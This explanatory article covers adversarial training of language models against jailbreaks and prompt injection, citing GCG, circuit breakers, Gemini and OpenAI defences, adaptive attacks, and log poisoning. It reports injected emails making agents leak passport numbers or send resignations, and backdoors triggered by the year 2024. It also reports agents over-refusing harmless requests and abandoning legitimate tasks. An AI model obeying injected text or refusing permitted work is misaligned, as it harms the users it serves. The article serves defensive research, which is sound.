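The inner search (max) finds the altered input on which the model does worst, and the outer step (min) adjusts the weights so that the model does better on that input. Suppose three hostile versions of the hotel page have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.1. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the good response's probability, the agent would respond well 82%, 61% and 5% of the time. Training on the worst version might cut its loss from 3.1 to 0.4. The version with a loss of 0.5 is then the worst, so the next round trains on it.

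The inner search is much easier over pixels than over text. Pixels have numerical values, so the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each value) shows how to adjust every pixel at once to raise the loss. Text consists of separate tokens, with no intermediate values between "refund" and "passport". *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that converting text into tokens isn't differentiable, so gradient methods can't be applied directly to text.

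An attacker can't try every possible 20-token string, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ of them. A well-known method called GCG uses gradients only as hints about which tokens to swap. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for one 20-token string.

A(x), the set of attacks allowed on input x, is also harder to define for text. The developer of an image classifier can consider only changes too small to see, which don't alter the subject of the picture, but someone who controls a web page that the model reads can write anything on it. The provider therefore trains against the worst attacks its search finds, and the model may still fail on others.

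### Methods from 2024

One early method, R2D2, runs the GCG search during training, so the model keeps facing new attacks. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that R2D2 used 6,558 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training.

Their own method, latent adversarial training, avoids the search over text by changing the model's activations instead. It treats the model as two parts. The first part, f, turns the text x into activations, and the second, g, turns those into a response. A simulated attacker adds a list of numbers δ to the activations:

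attacker: choose δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

trainer: choose θ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Here ỹ is a harmful answer, y is a refusal, and ε limits the size of the change. Since δ consists of numbers, the attacker can follow the gradient, just as with pixels. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a set-up in which ε is 6.0, the attacker takes 16 steps per search, and training lasts only 500 steps.

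Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with attacks on the model's first layer and with refusal training, which took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 19.7% to 3.9% with refusal training alone and to 0.9% with the combined method. When an attacker LLM reworded the requests, refusal training alone raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combined method lowered it to 3.3%. The combined method also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 2.5 points, and the researchers still found jailbreaks by hand.

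Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, left out the simulated attacker altogether. They reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write something harmful, whatever prompt led it there, so they trained the model to replace those states with useless ones. The training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of old and new activations), on harmful text

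retain loss = distance between old and new activations, on harmless text

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The rerouting loss pushes the activations for harmful text towards a right angle with their old direction. The model then tends to produce nonsense or stop. The retain loss keeps the other activations as they were. During training, the weight of the retain loss rises from zero and the weight of the rerouting loss falls by half, so that the two are equal at the end.

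The table gives Zou and colleagues' results for versions of Mistral 7B. All figures are attack success rates, except those for MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored out of 10.

| | Standard model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| An LLM rewords the request (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

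R2D2 did best against the kind of attack it had trained on, but reworded requests still succeeded 60% of the time. It also scored much lower on general ability, though part of that gap may come from differences in the models' earlier training.

Circuit breakers are better suited to stopping jailbreaks than prompt injection. Zou and colleagues designed them to block content that a model should never produce, such as instructions for making a drug. When a hidden instruction makes the travel agency's agent email a passport number, the email may look like any other, so the training has no distinctly harmful state to remove.

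### Google's training data for Gemini

To resist prompt injection, a model has to ignore the hostile text and still finish the user's task. It therefore needs training examples of both. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google built them for Gemini 2.5:

1. They generated varied fictional conversations in which an assistant used tools such as email and had access to private details.
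2. They ran automated attacks to find hidden instructions that made the model leak those details, then used the successes as seeds to generate many thousands more.
3. To get a good response to each attack, they added a warning after the hostile text telling the model not to reveal private information. They kept a response only if the model ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the attacks paired with these responses, and added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

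Because the good responses came from the model itself, the training changed its usual behaviour little. Google reports no noticeable loss of ability.

The researchers then attacked the new model with methods that adjusted to its replies. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
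|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP (an LLM rewrites the text and drops weak versions) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (also writes ordinary sentences) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (adds random-looking tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The six attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but TAP still nearly always worked against the calendar tool. The training may not have carried over well from one tool to another. Shi and colleagues also suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability offset some of the gain, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

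On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts written to beat Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say that testing with these prompts alone would have led them to conclude wrongly that the new model was much more robust.

### Training against an automated attacker

The main development since then is an attacker that is an LLM and improves through reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses one against its Atlas browser agent. The attacker tries each injection in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revises the text several times before choosing a final version. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI has an advantage over real attackers. In one attack the LLM attacker found, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. By December 2025, OpenAI had released a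 retrained version of the agent to all Atlas users.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, trained by self-play. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail. A defender earns one when it resists the attack and completes its original task, so it gains nothing by abandoning that task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computation to train it as for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes an already trained model's behaviour.

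In a test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. An attack that imitates the model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but this figure measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training data. According to The Decoder, about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeed.

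OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). An agent that reads web pages mostly faces indirect injections, and about one in 35 of these succeeded.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used self-play, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. They proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every input. In practice, nobody can check that training has reached this equilibrium, because that would require ruling out every possible attack.

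### More attacks can give a weaker defence

A search that finds many attacks may be finding the same one repeatedly. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282.

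The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), while the other copy failed on 11 (27.5%). That gap alone could be due to chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons.

He and colleagues partly blame repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that trick. Training rewarded both attackers for variety, but based the reward on differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could earn it by changing capital letters.

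PIPETTE breaks successful attacks down into reusable components and gives an extra reward for attacks that the known components can't explain. Models trained on the results resisted nearly all fixed injections in a standard test, but attackers that revised their text about 250 times per task succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks.

### Refusals and lost ability

A model can become safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In Zou and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers raised the share of harmless WildChat requests that Llama 3 8B refused from 2.2% to 6.2%, and the share that Mistral 7B refused from 2.0% to 3.4%. With Llama's increase, a provider that receives 10 million harmless requests a day would refuse 400,000 more of them.

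Agents can also learn to give up on legitimate tasks. Reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole task, which doesn't show which of the agent's words or actions caused a failure. An agent trained this way may learn to stop whenever a document looks suspicious, as He and colleagues found. The travel agency's agent might then abandon a booking because a hotel's page says "Email us to confirm your stay", which is an instruction but not an attack.

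Their remedy is to train the model with feedback on each token, discouraging tokens that serve the injected instruction and reinforcing those needed for the user's task. When there was no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks after this training, up slightly from 61.86% before.

Developers can also mix harmless examples into the training data. Zou and colleagues used ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Sheshadri and colleagues penalized some of their models for any change in output on ordinary conversations. For an agent, the mixture should include genuine pages and emails that contain instructions. Before and after training, the provider needs to measure how often attacks succeed, how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack, and how often it finishes when nobody is attacking.

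### Attackers who adapt

Defences have often failed once attackers adjusted to them. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past 12 published defences, among them circuit breakers and two methods of training against prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

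Newer models have the same weakness, though to very different degrees. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded 0.49–4.00% of the time. When the attacker could revise the text up to 64 times, the rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and 78.81–95.41% for the other five. Attackers got Sonnet 5 to give an answer they wanted 40.57% of the time, but to change something in an application only 7.90% of the time.

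The pattern is similar for jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resisted nearly all fixed disguises, and that most of the remaining jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks.

The number of attempts therefore matters when reading a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. VentureBeat reports that in one test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without added safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. Within 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, almost all attacks would have succeeded within 200 attempts, so some attacks must have had much lower odds per attempt than others.

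Later Claude models resist attacks better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, although the true success rate could be about 2%. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because successive models differ in many other ways.

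*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) is a smaller study in which the training is the main difference between the models compared. The method trains a model to have similar activations whether or not a request is wrapped in a jailbreak. It cut the success rate of fixed jailbreak templates from 62.6% to 0% on Qwen3-8B and from 73.5% to 11.2% on Gemma 4 E4B. The margin of error for the 0% result extends to 3.8%.

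Defenders reply that an attack can remain possible and still become too expensive or too easy to notice. Shi and colleagues argue that training combined with other defences raises the cost and skill an attack requires and pushes attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of working and, independently, a 10% chance of raising a flag. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the first flag is:

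0.20 × 0.90 ÷ (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) = 64%

If training cuts the success rate per attempt to 2%, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 15%. This helps only if someone acts on the flag, and it doesn't help if the attacker can practise on a similar open model, where the provider can't see the attempts.

Google's figures only partly support the claim about cost. TAP needed fewer queries to build its best email attack on Gemini 2.5 than on Gemini 2.0 (2,160 compared with 2,700), but the attack on 2.5 worked about half as often.

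### Retraining or updating the filter

| | Updating the filter | Retraining the model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Training can take under an hour, and release usually takes days | Hours for a small open model, but a leading model may have to wait for its next release |
| Cost | Low, since the filter is small | High for a leading model, which also needs a full set of new tests |
| Side effects | More blocked requests, which a change of threshold can reduce | Changes in refusals, ability or style, which may need more training to correct |
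| Who can do it | The provider, or a deployer with its own filter | The provider, or anyone who runs an open model |

Unlike the model itself, a filter has a threshold that the provider can adjust after training. For example, Anthropic gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than those for earlier models.

Retraining the model to resist attacks adds no separate check or delay to a request, because the model already processes the whole conversation. It also still works when a filter misses the attack. After an incident, a provider can update the filter first and save the attack for the model's next round of training.

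A deployer usually can't retrain a closed model. If it tries to harden one through fine-tuning, a data set full of attacks may fail the provider's checks. The deployer can move to a newer version that resists attacks better, but should first test that version on the deployer's own tasks.

The travel agency can also change the model's instructions. In Google's calendar test, TAP's success rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning about private information, compared with 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 with adversarial training alone. Combining the warning with adversarial training reduced the rate to 6.2%. The agency couldn't use such a warning everywhere, because its agent sometimes has to send passport details to an airline. Shi and colleagues also say the warning probably suits their simple test better than a longer attack.

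### Attack data planted in logs

Attackers can poison the model's training data as well as a filter's. Suppose a rival of a hotel chain sends thousands of crude injections that all mention the chain's name. The provider's filter logs them, and the provider trains its model to ignore them. The model might learn to ignore any text that mentions the chain, and the travel agency's agent would then skip the chain's genuine pages.

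An attacker could also try to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears in its input. Backdoors are hard to remove because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment on a model built to misbehave when its prompt suggested that the year was 2024. Ordinary adversarial training could even strengthen that backdoor. They found that when the trigger was unknown, latent adversarial training removed backdoors much better, but the developer still needs a rough idea of the bad behaviour to train against.

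The safest rule is never to copy the "good" responses from logs. In Google's method, the model writes them and a classifier checks them, so even if a provider took the attacks from real traffic, an attacker would control only the input. A provider can take further precautions:

- It can train only on generated variants, as in rapid response, and keep the original names and phrases out of them.
- It can limit how much any group of linked accounts contributes. If 6,000 of 10,000 recorded attacks come from one group and the provider keeps only 100 of those, the group's share falls from 60% to 2.4%.
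- It can compare the old and new models on harmless requests that contain names and phrases common in the attack data. A jump in refusals for one company's name suggests planted data.
- It can record which log entries went into each version of the model, so that it can remove the planted ones and train again from an earlier version.

Automated attackers reduce this risk because they produce training data without using customers' logs. Some risk remains because OpenAI also feeds techniques it observes in real attacks into its Atlas training loop. A person should check those techniques before the automated attacker produces thousands of examples of them.
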